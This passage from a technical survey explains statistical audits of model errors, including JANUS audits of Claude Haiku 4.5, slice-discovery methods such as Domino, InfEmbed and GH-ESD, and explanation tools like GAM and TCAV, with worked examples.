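Suppose there are 10 real features and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 25 points, six real features and eight decoys pass. Eight is 4% of the decoys, and 4% of the 10 real features is 0.4, so the estimated share of false results among the six is 0.4 ÷ 6, or about 7%. At 20 points, seven real features and 20 decoys pass, and the share rises to 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold with an estimate of at most 10%, which in this example is 25 points.

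### Three audits of Claude Haiku 4.5

Repantis and colleagues used JANUS to audit Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. In the first audit, they built 160 questions with a known difficulty. For each question, the model had to find a project's renewal code in a document full of tables. In half of the questions, one table linked the project directly to its code. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. The model got 102 questions right. Its error rate was 65% on the long lookup chains and 7.5% on the direct lookups.

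The researchers also varied the wording of the question, the layout of the tables, the position of the needed rows and the presence of confusingly similar rows. They gave JANUS the five features and five combinations of them, and it confirmed six of the ten.

| Confirmed pattern | Errors inside | Errors elsewhere | Gap, discovery | Gap, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 points | 48 points |
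| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain, similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Long chain, flattened tables | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
| Needed rows near the end | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

Five of the six patterns involve long chains, and Repantis and colleagues treat them as one finding. This makes sense because flattening the tables did not make long chains harder. Long chains in flattened tables had a lower error rate (57.5%) than long chains in general (65%). The combination passed because its comparison set included all the easy short-chain questions. A behaviour description based on this row could wrongly lead users to avoid flattened tables.

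In several errors, the model returned a code from the middle of the chain, such as the vendor's, as if it had stopped early. The sixth pattern, that the model did better when the needed rows were near the ends of the tables, was unexpected. The researchers treat it as particular to this experiment. When they repeated the analysis with 200 different splits of the same answers, JANUS confirmed the long-chain pattern in all 200 and the row-position pattern in 144.

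The other two audits used public benchmarks, where nobody knew the real patterns. MuSiQue has questions that require facts from several paragraphs. The model got 84 of 150 right, and JANUS tested seven features, such as the number of reasoning steps. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, and the audit used 115 of the shorter ones. The model got 56 right, and JANUS tested 41 features. No feature in either audit passed even the first stage.

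On the same answers, SliceLine listed slices with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue and 85–93% on LongBench v2, compared with 44% and 51% overall. The 93% slice contained shorter documents that had few names and shared many words with the question. This slice was never on JANUS's list, so JANUS did not reject it. SliceLine could combine features freely and use features that JANUS had excluded for having too few examples on one side. The comparison shows that a search can produce alarming error rates where JANUS confirms nothing, but it does not show that SliceLine's slices are false.

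A separate analysis of LongBench v2 gives more direct evidence that selection exaggerates gaps. Of 34 features, 20 had a gap of at least ten points on the discovery set. Only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out set. The feature's p-value of 0.008 would look convincing in a single test, but it rose to 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 34 features.

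### False reports and missed patterns

The decoys themselves brought no visible advantage. Repantis and colleagues also ran permutation tests on the same features and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results, with a 10% limit and the same held-out check. This confirmed the same six patterns in the first audit and none on the benchmarks. A stricter test, which compares each gap with the largest gap from any feature in each shuffle, confirmed three patterns in the first audit and none on the benchmarks.

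The researchers then tested how often each method reports a pattern when none exists. They shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, which removes any real pattern, and counted how often each method confirmed at least one feature. To see how often JANUS misses a real pattern, they simulated audits of the same size in which one feature raised the error rate from 40% by a chosen amount. The table shows both results.

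| Audit | False report, Benjamini–Hochberg | False report, JANUS | JANUS finds a real 5-point gap | JANUS finds a real 15-point gap | Real gap JANUS finds about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS made more false reports in every audit, and the difference was largest on LongBench v2, where it had 41 features but only 100 decoys. With so few decoys, a single real feature passes the first stage if its gap is larger than every decoy's. If all 141 gaps are due to chance and independent, the largest belongs to a real feature 41 ÷ 141 = 29% of the time. Something passed the first stage in 23% of shuffled audits, which is close to this estimate. In a related experiment, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the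 rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%. Decoys are easy to make, so there is little reason to use only 100, but Repantis and colleagues do not claim that any particular number is safe.

The missed patterns matter more for interpreting the benchmark results. If one feature of the LongBench v2 questions truly raised the error rate by 15 points, an audit of this size would miss it about 96% of the time. JANUS would usually confirm nothing whether or not such a pattern existed, so confirming nothing is very weak evidence that there is none. The result is better evidence against a single gap of 50 points in a feature shared by about half of the questions. It provides no evidence about features that weren't on the list. The researchers did not run the same simulation for Benjamini–Hochberg, so the figures do not show whether it would miss fewer patterns.

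The remedy is more data, and the held-out check alone gives a rough idea of how much. For an 80% chance that a real gap d reaches the ten-point minimum, the number of held-out examples should be at least about:

0.71 ÷ (d − 0.10)² × [e₁(1 − e₁) ÷ s + e₀(1 − e₀) ÷ (1 − s)]

Here e₁ and e₀ are the error rates inside and outside the slice, and s is the slice's share of the examples. For error rates of 55% and 40% and a slice that covers half the data, the formula gives about 280 held-out examples, but the three audits had only 60 to 80. A slice with three conditions might cover only an eighth of the data and would need about 640. Real gaps below ten points will usually fail however many examples there are, because they are smaller than the minimum gap.

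## Finding and naming groups that nobody has labelled

SliceLine and JANUS can only test features that are already on a list. *Slice discovery* is the automated search for groups on which a model does badly when nobody has labelled the groups beforehand. Most methods for images follow the same recipe:

1. They turn each held-out picture into an embedding.
2. They cluster the embeddings in a way that takes the model's errors into account.
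3. A person or a program describes what the pictures in each bad cluster have in common.

Ordinary clustering isn't enough for the second step, because pictures can look alike without being equally hard for the model. Photographs of road signs might fall into a motorway cluster and a village cluster, with the snow photographs split between them. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding each picture's loss to its embedding as an extra number often fails to bring out the bad groups, probably because one number has little effect among hundreds of others.

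### What the methods treat as alike

The methods differ mainly in how they define a coherent group. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compare the designs of several of them in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*.

GEORGE (Sohoni and colleagues, 2020) clusters pictures of the same class by their embeddings in the network under study, sometimes after compressing each embedding to one or two numbers. A group is coherent if the network represents its members similarly. Spotlight, by d'Eon and colleagues, uses the same kind of embedding but searches for one round region at a time where the average loss is highest. The region has a minimum size so that it can't shrink to a handful of errors.

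Barlow (Singla and colleagues, 2021) takes features from a separate network trained to resist small deliberate changes to a picture, and uses them in a decision tree that splits the pictures into groups. The pictures in each group therefore meet the same few conditions, such as a high value for one feature and a low value for another.

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, compresses the network's embedding of each picture to two numbers and adds the network's confidence in the correct class as a third. It then clusters pictures that have similar values for all three. PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors in 50 pictures scores 0.4 × 20 = 8, so it ranks above a cluster of five misclassified pictures, which scores 1 × 5 = 5.

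All four methods define coherence by similarity between embeddings or features. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason". Its method, InfEmbed, looks for that reason in the training data. It estimates how much retraining the network without a given training example would change the loss on a test example. It then groups test examples that the same training examples affect in similar ways.

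If only the network's last layer is considered, two examples tend to fall in the same group when this product is high:

similarity = (y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

In this formula, x is an example's embedding, p lists the probabilities the network gives to each label, and y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The dashes mark the second example, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the two labels are "stop" and "speed limit", and the network gives a stop sign a 10% probability of being a stop sign. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9). For a second stop sign with the same error, the first part of the product is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. For a stop sign that the network gets right with 90% confidence, it is 0.18. For a speed limit sign mistaken for a stop sign with the same confidence, it is −1.62. The formula therefore separates errors from correct answers,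 and different kinds of error from each other.

A group can be coherent in this sense and still be hard to describe in words. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, InfEmbed found a group made up mainly of vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training pictures that contributed most to the group's errors all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. This clue can help a developer, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to work out which feature of the training pictures caused the errors.

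They also tested InfEmbed on errors whose cause they knew. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and trained a network to estimate age from the X-rays. The network then failed on unmarked X-rays from that age group. For each kind of mark, about 80% of the training examples that InfEmbed identified as causing the errors in the worst-performing group had that mark.

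### How Domino finds and names a group

Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method, was the first to name the groups it finds, and later researchers usually compare their methods with it. For photographs, it uses embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and a text describing it have similar embeddings. For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, the researchers trained similar networks on the X-rays or recordings and doctors' reports.

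Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which assumes that each example belongs to one of 25 hidden slices. Each slice has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of correct labels and a mix of model predictions. If most labels in a slice are "no bird" and most predictions are "bird", the model is usually wrong there. How well an example fits a slice depends on:

slice's share of the data × P(embedding) × P(label)^γ × P(prediction)^γ

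Each P is the probability (for embeddings, the probability density) of the example's value within that slice. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

For example, two slices might be the same size and have the same mix of labels. The model makes a certain wrong prediction for 90% of the examples in slice A and 10% of those in slice B. It makes the same wrong prediction for a new picture, whose embedding fits B ten times better than A. With γ = 0, errors don't count, and the picture has a 9% chance of belonging to A. That chance rises to 47% with γ = 1, 89% with γ = 2, and almost 100% with γ = 10.

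The researchers used γ = 10. Closeness still matters at this setting because real embeddings contain many numbers, so one slice can fit a picture's embedding millions of times better than another. They advise lowering γ when the slices seem incoherent and raising it when the model isn't doing badly on them.

To fit the model, Domino starts with groups whose members nearly all have the same label and prediction. It then alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each slice and recalculating each slice from its likely members. At the end, it keeps the slices where the mix of predictions differs most from the mix of labels.

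The naming step uses the fact that CLIP puts pictures and text in the same space:

1. Domino averages the embeddings of the pictures in the slice.
2. It subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
3. It multiplies the result, number by number, with the embedding of each phrase on a long list and adds up the products.
4. The phrase with the highest total becomes the name.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. The slice average is (0.6, 0.5), the average for all road signs is (0.6, 0.1), "a photo of a sign" is (0.9, 0.1) and "a photo of snow" is (0.1, 0.9). Without subtracting the road-sign average, "sign" would score higher than "snow" (0.59 to 0.51). That label is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the slice from other road signs. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0.4), and "snow" scores higher (0.36 to 0.04).

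A group can get the right name only if that name is on the list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, the list consisted of "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For celebrity portraits, a language model filled in templates, and for medical data, the phrases came from doctors' reports. A list of single words can include "snow" but not "a bicycle partly hidden by a person".

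### Testing with planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers usually test slice discovery on models in which they have planted a weakness. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted three kinds, based on a survey of previously reported failures. The table also gives the share of natural-image tests in which Domino ranked the planted slice's name, or a synonym, first or in the top ten.

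| Planted slice | How it was made | Name ranked first | Name in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | One kind of example is only 1–10% of its class | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlated | The label has a correlation of 0.2–0.8 with another feature | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisily labelled | 1–30% of the labels for one kind of example are wrong | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These rates are impressive, since picking one of 10,000 phrases at random would almost never give the right name. But a developer who read only the top suggestion would get a different name from the one the researchers planted in about six cases out of ten.

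The researchers trained a model for each test and kept the test only if the model did clearly worse on the planted slice. This left 1,235 tests, of which 984 used natural images, 221 used chest X-rays and 30 used brain recordings. Domino found the planted slice in 36% of these tests, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

A simple baseline did better than Domino's mixture model on correlated slices in natural images. Without using an embedding, it sorts examples into the cells of a *confusion matrix*, a table with one cell for each combination of correct label and prediction, and treats each cell as a slice. Suppose 400 pictures show a bird against the sky and 100 show a bird without sky. A model that relies on the sky misses 10% of the first kind and 60% of the second, or 40 and 60 birds. In the cell for missed birds, 60% of the pictures therefore have no sky, compared with 20%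 of all bird pictures.

Correlated slices made up 706 of the 1,235 settings, so this is a large exception. A developer who suspects a shortcut should look through the confusion matrix before trying more complicated methods. However, the matrix doesn't name the group, and one cell can mix errors with different causes. On rare and noisily labelled slices in natural images, Domino's mixture model did about twice as well as GEORGE, the next-best method. Its average *precision-at-10* was 0.64, meaning that about six of the ten examples it most confidently assigned to a slice belonged to the planted slice.

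For trained image classifiers, embeddings from CLIP and another general-purpose image network both beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 15 percentage points, though the gap was much smaller for correlated slices. A classifier that relies on the sky has to represent the sky, but it may not represent a rare kind of picture that it never learned to tell apart from others.

### Measuring coherence directly

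Domino and PlaneSpot get coherent groups indirectly, through clustering. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a number for coherence that a computer can maximise. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space and define:

compactness = links between members of the slice ÷ number of members

Five photographs with 12 links among them have a compactness of 2.4. The measure follows chains of neighbours, so a slice can be compact even if its two ends are far apart. On a set of celebrity portraits, compactness rose whenever the researchers narrowed a group, for example from blond people (0.35) to blond women (0.38). They expected the variance of the embeddings, a more obvious measure, to fall each time, but it did not always do so.

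Their method, MCSD, gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise:

(sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ) + λ × (sum of wᵢ × wⱼ over all links from i to j)

The total weight cannot exceed a set share of the dataset. The first part favours errors, the second favours groups of close neighbours, and λ balances them, much as γ does in Domino. MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for models that locate objects in a picture. In driving scenes, it found a group on which a pedestrian detector's score fell from 71.4 to 53.8. The sampled pictures from this group were all taken at night.

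Yu and colleagues compared four methods on 886 settings from a public collection of planted slices based on Domino's. The table gives precision-at-10 as a percentage.

| Method | Correlated | Rare | Noisily labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

MCSD also had the highest compactness, but that is weak evidence in its favour because it is designed to maximise compactness. Precision against the planted slices is a fairer test, and on correlated slices about half of the top ten examples did not belong to the planted slice.

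InfEmbed also beat Domino in Wang and colleagues' experiments on natural images, by 0.65 to 0.40 on rare slices, 0.55 to 0.45 on correlated ones and 0.67 to 0.60 on noisily labelled ones. In the other paper, Domino scored 0.525 on rare slices. Because the same method's scores differ this much, we can't tell from the two papers whether MCSD or InfEmbed is better.

### A benchmark that reverses the ranking

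PlaneSpot came last in Yu and colleagues' comparison but first in the one by Plumb and colleagues, who introduced it. Plumb and colleagues generated simple pictures of squares, circles and other shapes and trained networks to say whether a square was present. In each set of pictures, they chose one to three groups, such as pictures with a small blue circle and a striped square, and gave every training picture in those groups the wrong label. The networks were about 99% accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them, so the benchmark, called SpotCheck, includes a complete list of each network's weaknesses.

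It also has a stricter definition of success. At least 80% of a returned group must lie within a planted group, and the returned groups that pass this test must together cover at least 80% of the planted one. Suppose a planted group has 100 pictures. A method returns one group of 50, of which 45 belong, and a separate group of 40, of which 38 belong. Together they cover 83, so the method has found the planted group. A method that found only ten of the 100 would still get a perfect precision-at-10 score.

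The researchers repeated the experiment with real photographs, planting weaknesses such as "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%. The table shows the average share of planted groups found.

| Method | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

All four methods found far fewer groups in photographs, despite the more lenient thresholds. They also did worse when a network had several weaknesses, often because they merged two into one. Domino's original tests mostly avoided this difficulty by planting a single weakness.

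The way the weakness was planted may explain part of PlaneSpot's advantage. A network that learns to give the opposite answer for one group of pictures probably represents that group separately, which would help methods that use the network's own embedding. The weaknesses in the collection that Yu and colleagues used were subtler. To choose the better method, a developer would need to know which kind of weakness a real model has, but that is usually what they are trying to find out.

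On a version of SpotCheck with fewer features, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted groups and PlaneSpot found 85%. InfEmbed also had more false alarms, with 15% of its groups matching no planted weakness, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

### Naming the features before forming the groups

Automatic descriptions of groups, like those Domino produces, can be nonsense. Researchers found examples such as "a photo of setup by banana" and "a photo of skiing at sandal". *HiBug* avoids this problem by naming features before it searches for groups. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, suggests features that might matter for the task. Models that handle both pictures and text then tag each picture with those features, and *HiBug* searches the tags for groups.

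*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) extends this approach. The original method's features mostly described the main object, so HiBug2 also asks for features of the background and of the whole image, such as clutter and sharpness. It shows a language model pairs of pictures from the dataset and asks how the two pictures differ. It also asks which features could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The language model then chooses a set of possible tags for each feature and tags every picture.

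Like SliceLine, the search adds one tag at a time and skips small groups, in this case those with fewer than ten pictures. It also drops a combination of tags if the model does better on that group than on one of the broader groups it came from. The main experiments use combinations of three tags and report every combination on which the model scores at least 0.2 below its overall score.

The resulting lists are too long to read. For a classifier of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086 groups, including one of white teddy bears that aren't holding anything, which the classifier confused with polar bears. For the smallest of four models that locate people's limbs, it reported 11,357 groups.

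Many of these groups overlap, and some are probably due to chance. The bear classifier was 78% accurate in a separate test. If it were 78% accurate on every kind of picture, it would still get five or fewer right in about 5% of random groups of ten, few enough for the group to count as bad. Chen and colleagues do not correct for the number of groups searched. They argue that occasional tagging errors don't matter much because a few wrong tags barely change a group's average. This is reasonable for large groups, but in a group of ten, two wrong tags can change the accuracy by 20 points.

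Better evidence that the worst groups are real comes from comparing models. Across four models that detect cars and pedestrians, the worst tenth of groups overlapped by 86% on average. Chance errors would not agree so closely, although a few unusually hard or mislabelled pictures could make all four models look bad on the same groups. The overlap was only 31% for the three bear classifiers.

The groups also helped the researchers choose new training data. When they added 500 pictures to the bear classifier's training set, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% if the pictures came from the worst groups, to 83.2% if they were chosen with the original HiBug, and to 81.7% if they were chosen at random. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more data. For a car and pedestrian detector, random pictures added only 0.4 points, while pictures chosen with HiBug2 added 3.2.

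A language model can guess weaknesses without seeing any errors. When Chen and colleagues asked one to propose difficult combinations of tags for a task, the tested models performed on average 18% to 27% worse on these combinations than they did overall. This suggests that many weaknesses are predictable from the task, but such guesses can't reveal what is unusual about a particular model.

### Full sentences and real detector failures

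A list of tags is a poor way to describe a relationship. "Bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" don't say which of the two is hidden. GH-ESD, described by Zhang in a paper first released in December 2025, therefore starts from full sentences. A language model proposes situations in which a detector might fail, and a second source of proposals is captions of objects in the dataset. A model that handles pictures and text then looks at each object and answers whether the sentence is true of it. Its raw scores for "yes" and "no", a and b, become a match score between 0 and 1:

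match score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = 2 and b = 0, the match score is 0.88. Scoring objects instead of whole pictures matters because a street scene can contain one missed bicycle and ten correctly detected cars.

GH-ESD tests whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger. It sorts the objects by match score, fits a straight line to the errors within a moving window, and keeps the sentence if the steepest slope in any window is above 0.2. This test is weak when windows are small, and a window may contain as few as five objects. Suppose five objects have match scores from 0.90 to 0.94 in steps of 0.01, and the detector is wrong only on the one at 0.93. That single error gives a slope of 10, far above the threshold. A rank correlation with a significance test, which the researchers also tried, is the safer choice. It did slightly better (an F1 of 0.78 instead of 0.77) and still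 worked after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

To test the method, the team built GESD, a benchmark based on real detector failures. They collected errors from four object detectors and one model that outlines objects, all run on about 12,000 public pictures. Three experienced researchers studied these errors and wrote 21 descriptions for detection and 21 for outlining, such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Annotators then spent 1,500 hours checking which objects fitted each description.

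The next table gives average precision on the detection slices for the top 5, 10 and 20 objects. FACTS is an embedding method that first strengthens a model's reliance on misleading correlations to make them easier to find.

| Method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| HiBug2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| HiBug | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| FACTS | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

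HiBug2 and GH-ESD used different language models. When the researchers gave HiBug2 GH-ESD's model, its score for the top 10 stayed at 0.63, so the language model doesn't explain the difference in their scores. FACTS was at a disadvantage because it was designed for whole pictures, and the researchers had to mark a picture as wrong if any object in it was wrong.

GH-ESD's output is also much shorter, with 102 descriptions compared with HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's descriptions matched one of the experts' slices and that they covered 90% of those slices. For HiBug2, the figures were 36% and 71%. The same model had proposed GH-ESD's sentences, so it may have favoured them.

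Most of GH-ESD's success came from the language model's general knowledge. The model's proposals alone reached 0.62 for the top 10, the captions alone 0.21, and the two together 0.73. The experts' descriptions may favour this approach, because a language model is good at proposing the kinds of difficulty that experts write down. A weakness that no expert noticed would not be in the benchmark, so finding it would not raise any method's score.

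Zhang also reports that one of the slices, bicycles partly hidden by a person, helped to improve a detector. Ordinary extra training on bicycle pictures raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, and giving more weight to pictures that matched the slice raised it to 33.6. But the weighted run also used a learning rate five times as high, which may account for some of the gain.

### What planted slices can and cannot establish

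When researchers plant a slice, they know at least one right answer and can count how often a method misses it, but they usually don't know all the right answers. A network trained to have trouble with birds without sky may also have trouble with blurred birds. If a method reports the blurred birds, the benchmark counts a real discovery as a miss. Domino's 36% may therefore understate how often it finds groups that the network has trouble with.

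Researchers have tried to remove these other faults. Eyuboglu and colleagues ran extra tests with simulated predictions. For natural images, these were right 40% of the time inside the planted slice and 75% elsewhere, with the other errors spread at random. Domino often did better on these than on trained models. Unlisted faults in the trained models may be one reason, but another may be that the simulated accuracy gap was larger than in many of them. In GESD, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the experts' slices with the correct answer. This keeps the real listed failures but makes the detector unrealistically perfect everywhere else, so its weak spots are easier to find than an ordinary detector's.

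Planted slices can also make a method look better than it would be in practice. They come from labels that a dataset already has, so each has a short name, while a real weakness like the snakes and clocks may not have one. Researchers can also tune a method's settings on models whose weaknesses they know. Plumb and colleagues tuned on 20 such models and found that the settings made a large difference, but a developer with one unexplained model has no known weaknesses to tune on. Planting also sometimes fails with real photographs. Of the 90 networks in their main set, 25 did not learn all the intended weaknesses, so the researchers had to leave them out.

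Benchmarks are even less useful for testing whether a name is true, because the researchers have already confirmed that the model does badly on the group that the right name describes. In practice, the method selects errors first, so a name can fit every example the method returns even if the model does not generally do badly on the group described.

One of InfEmbed's results raises this doubt. It found 45 business stories that a network for sorting news by subject had labelled "world". Wang and colleagues noticed country names in them and suggest that the network may label any story with a country name as "world". But the network was right on 93% of all test stories, so it may also have labelled many business stories about foreign countries correctly. The suggestion can only be tested by counting how many of all the held-out business stories that name a country were labelled "world".

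Checks of this kind do reject plausible names. GH-ESD's language model generated a description predicting that a detector would have trouble with very distant cars. The errors showed no consistent trend as the match to this description became stronger, so the method discarded it.

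## Testing why a model treats a group differently

A count of errors can show that a classifier does worse on snow photographs, but not that snow is the reason. Winter days are short, so snow photographs may also be darker than the rest. Lighting would then be a *confounder*, a feature related to both the suspected cause and the errors.

The next table gives invented results for 1,000 held-out photographs of road signs.

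| Lighting | Snow | No snow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 38 of 40 right (95%) | 665 of 700 right (95%) | 0 points |
| Dark | 96 of 160 right (60%) | 60 of 100 right (60%) | 0 points |
| All | 134 of 200 right (67%) | 725 of 800 right (90.6%) | 23.6 points |

Overall, the classifier is 23.6 points less accurate on photographs with snow, but it is equally accurate with and without snow when the lighting is the same. The gap arises because 80% of the snow photographs are dark, compared with 12.5% of the others, and the classifier is 35 points less accurate on dark photographs, whether or not they contain snow. Olesen and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they equalised the share of chest drains among men and women.

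Holding lighting fixed leaves fewer photographs in each comparison. With only 40 snow photographs in daylight, these results are still compatible with a true gap of about 7 points. If every snow photograph were dark, no calculation could separate the effects of snow and darkness. A developer can also only hold fixed the features that someone has labelled. If the dark photographs all came from one cheap camera, the camera might be the real cause rather than the darkness.

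"The classifier misses more signs in snow photographs" is still a true behaviour description, and it is a useful warning about photographs like the ones tested. But users might conclude that the classifier works well on dark nights without snow, even though it gets only 60% right in those conditions.

Researchers can also look for the cause in the model. They can summarise explanations of individual outputs, measure how sensitive the model is to a feature, or change the feature and see whether the output changes.

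### Summarising the reasons for single outputs

Methods such as LIME give each feature a weight for one output, and the list of these weights is called an *attribution*. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) presents GAM, a method that converts each attribution into percentages, clusters similar attributions, and reports each cluster's size and most central attribution. The percentages don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

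GAM compares two attributions by finding pairs of features that they rank in opposite orders. Each such pair adds wᵢ × wⱼ to the distance, where w is the product of a feature's percentages in the two attributions. Suppose a model's output depends 60% on age and 40% on family history for one patient, and the reverse for another. Both values of w are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the distance is 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.058. If the percentages were 99 and 1 for one patient and the reverse for the other, the distance would be only 0.0001. The formula therefore gives a smaller distance between patients with almost completely opposite attributions than between patients with mildly different ones. The other distance that Ibrahim and colleagues offer has the same problem.

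GAM still worked on simple artificial data, because attributions that rank the features in the same order have a distance of zero. The researchers built a dataset where only feature A was informative for half of the examples and only feature B for the other half. Using LIME, GAM split 2,000 examples into groups of 953 and 1,047, close to the correct even split. When the researchers switched to Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that compares each input with a neutral one, the groups had 610 and 1,390 examples. A statement such as "for 31% of cases, the model relies mainly on feature A" can therefore depend heavily on the attribution method.

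GAM doesn't provide a rule for deciding which group a new example belongs to. GIME, from Gao, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Groupwise Explanations for Black-Box Models*, learns the explanations and the groups together. Each group has a weighted sum of features that imitates the model, and a second short list of features that determines which examples belong to the group. GIME adjusts both to minimise:

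sum over all examples and groups of P(example belongs to group) × (error of the group's weighted sum near the example)

For a model that predicts cars' fuel economy, GIME found four groups of cars, defined partly by where they were made. The largest group, with 43% of the cars, contained American cars with many cylinders. The model's predictions for this group were the least sensitive to the cars' features.

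On film reviews, GIME's 20 explanations gave the same label as the network for 77% of slightly altered copies of new reviews, compared with 74% for a method that clustered finished LIME explanations. Gao and colleagues also asked five people to predict a model's outputs for five new examples with each method. For reviews, they got 84% right with GIME and 76% with the next-best method, a difference of only two answers out of 25.

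Meng and colleagues point out a problem with averaging attributions within a group. LIME tests altered inputs that may fall outside the group, so two models that behave identically on older patients can get different explanations for older patients because they treat younger ones differently. CohEx reduces this problem by repeating three steps:

1. It assigns each example to the nearest of several central examples, chosen at random to begin with.
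2. It recalculates every attribution using only examples from the same group.
3. It chooses new central examples so that attributions within each group are more alike.

To test this, Meng and colleagues kept a model's outputs the same inside a group, randomised some of its outputs outside the group, and measured how much the group's explanation changed. In a test on predicting bicycle rentals, the explanation changed by 0.50 with CohEx and by 2.53 with the next-best method.

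However, the groups CohEx finds can change from run to run. The researchers ran each method several times on the same data and measured how closely the groupings matched, with 100% meaning identical and about 0% meaning unrelated. CohEx scored 44% on bicycle rentals and 33% on handwritten digits, while a method that splits the data with a decision tree scored 100% on both. A developer who runs CohEx once could therefore describe groups that would not appear in the next run.

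These methods can support statements such as "for older patients, the model's prediction depends little on family history", if the result holds across several runs and attribution methods. They don't show why the model is wrong about a group, because features also get large weights when the model is right.

### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

A photograph's input features are its pixels, and a weight for one pixel means little to anyone. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead measure a network's sensitivity to a "concept", the usual word in this research for a human-named feature. Their method, TCAV, lets a person define the concept with example pictures. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, it works as follows:

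1. A person collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of the experiments, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. The network processes both sets, and TCAV records the values in one of its layers.
3. TCAV trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of values. The direction that leads most directly from "random" to "striped" is the *concept activation vector*, v.
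4. For each zebra picture, TCAV calculates how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the layer's values moved slightly in that direction.
5. The result is the share of zebra pictures for which the score would rise.

In symbols, if g lists how quickly the zebra score changes with each value in the layer, then:

sensitivity S = g · v

TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S above 0) ÷ (all zebra pictures)

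Suppose the layer has only two values, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (2, −1) for one picture. Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. It would still be 0.9 if those 90 values were a thousand times smaller, so a high TCAV score doesn't mean the concept has a large effect.

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

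TCAV was tested on networks trained with pictures that had a caption such as "cab" written on them. In some training sets the captions were always right, and in others many were random words. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had learned to use the picture or the caption. TCAV's scores for the two closely matched these results. By contrast, 50 people shown maps of the most important pixels correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

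Kim and colleagues also used TCAV to study why a network that graded diabetic eye damage often rated mild cases as moderate. They found that for mild cases the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate ones. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight in mild cases. The finding fits the errors but doesn't prove that the aneurysms caused them.

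Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that TCAV scores can mislead because a concept can have a positive effect in one layer and a negative effect in the next. A developer who tests only one layer would not notice this. In tests with artificial shapes, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest for 23% of the combinations of concept and class. For a network trained on ImageNet, the figure was 14%.

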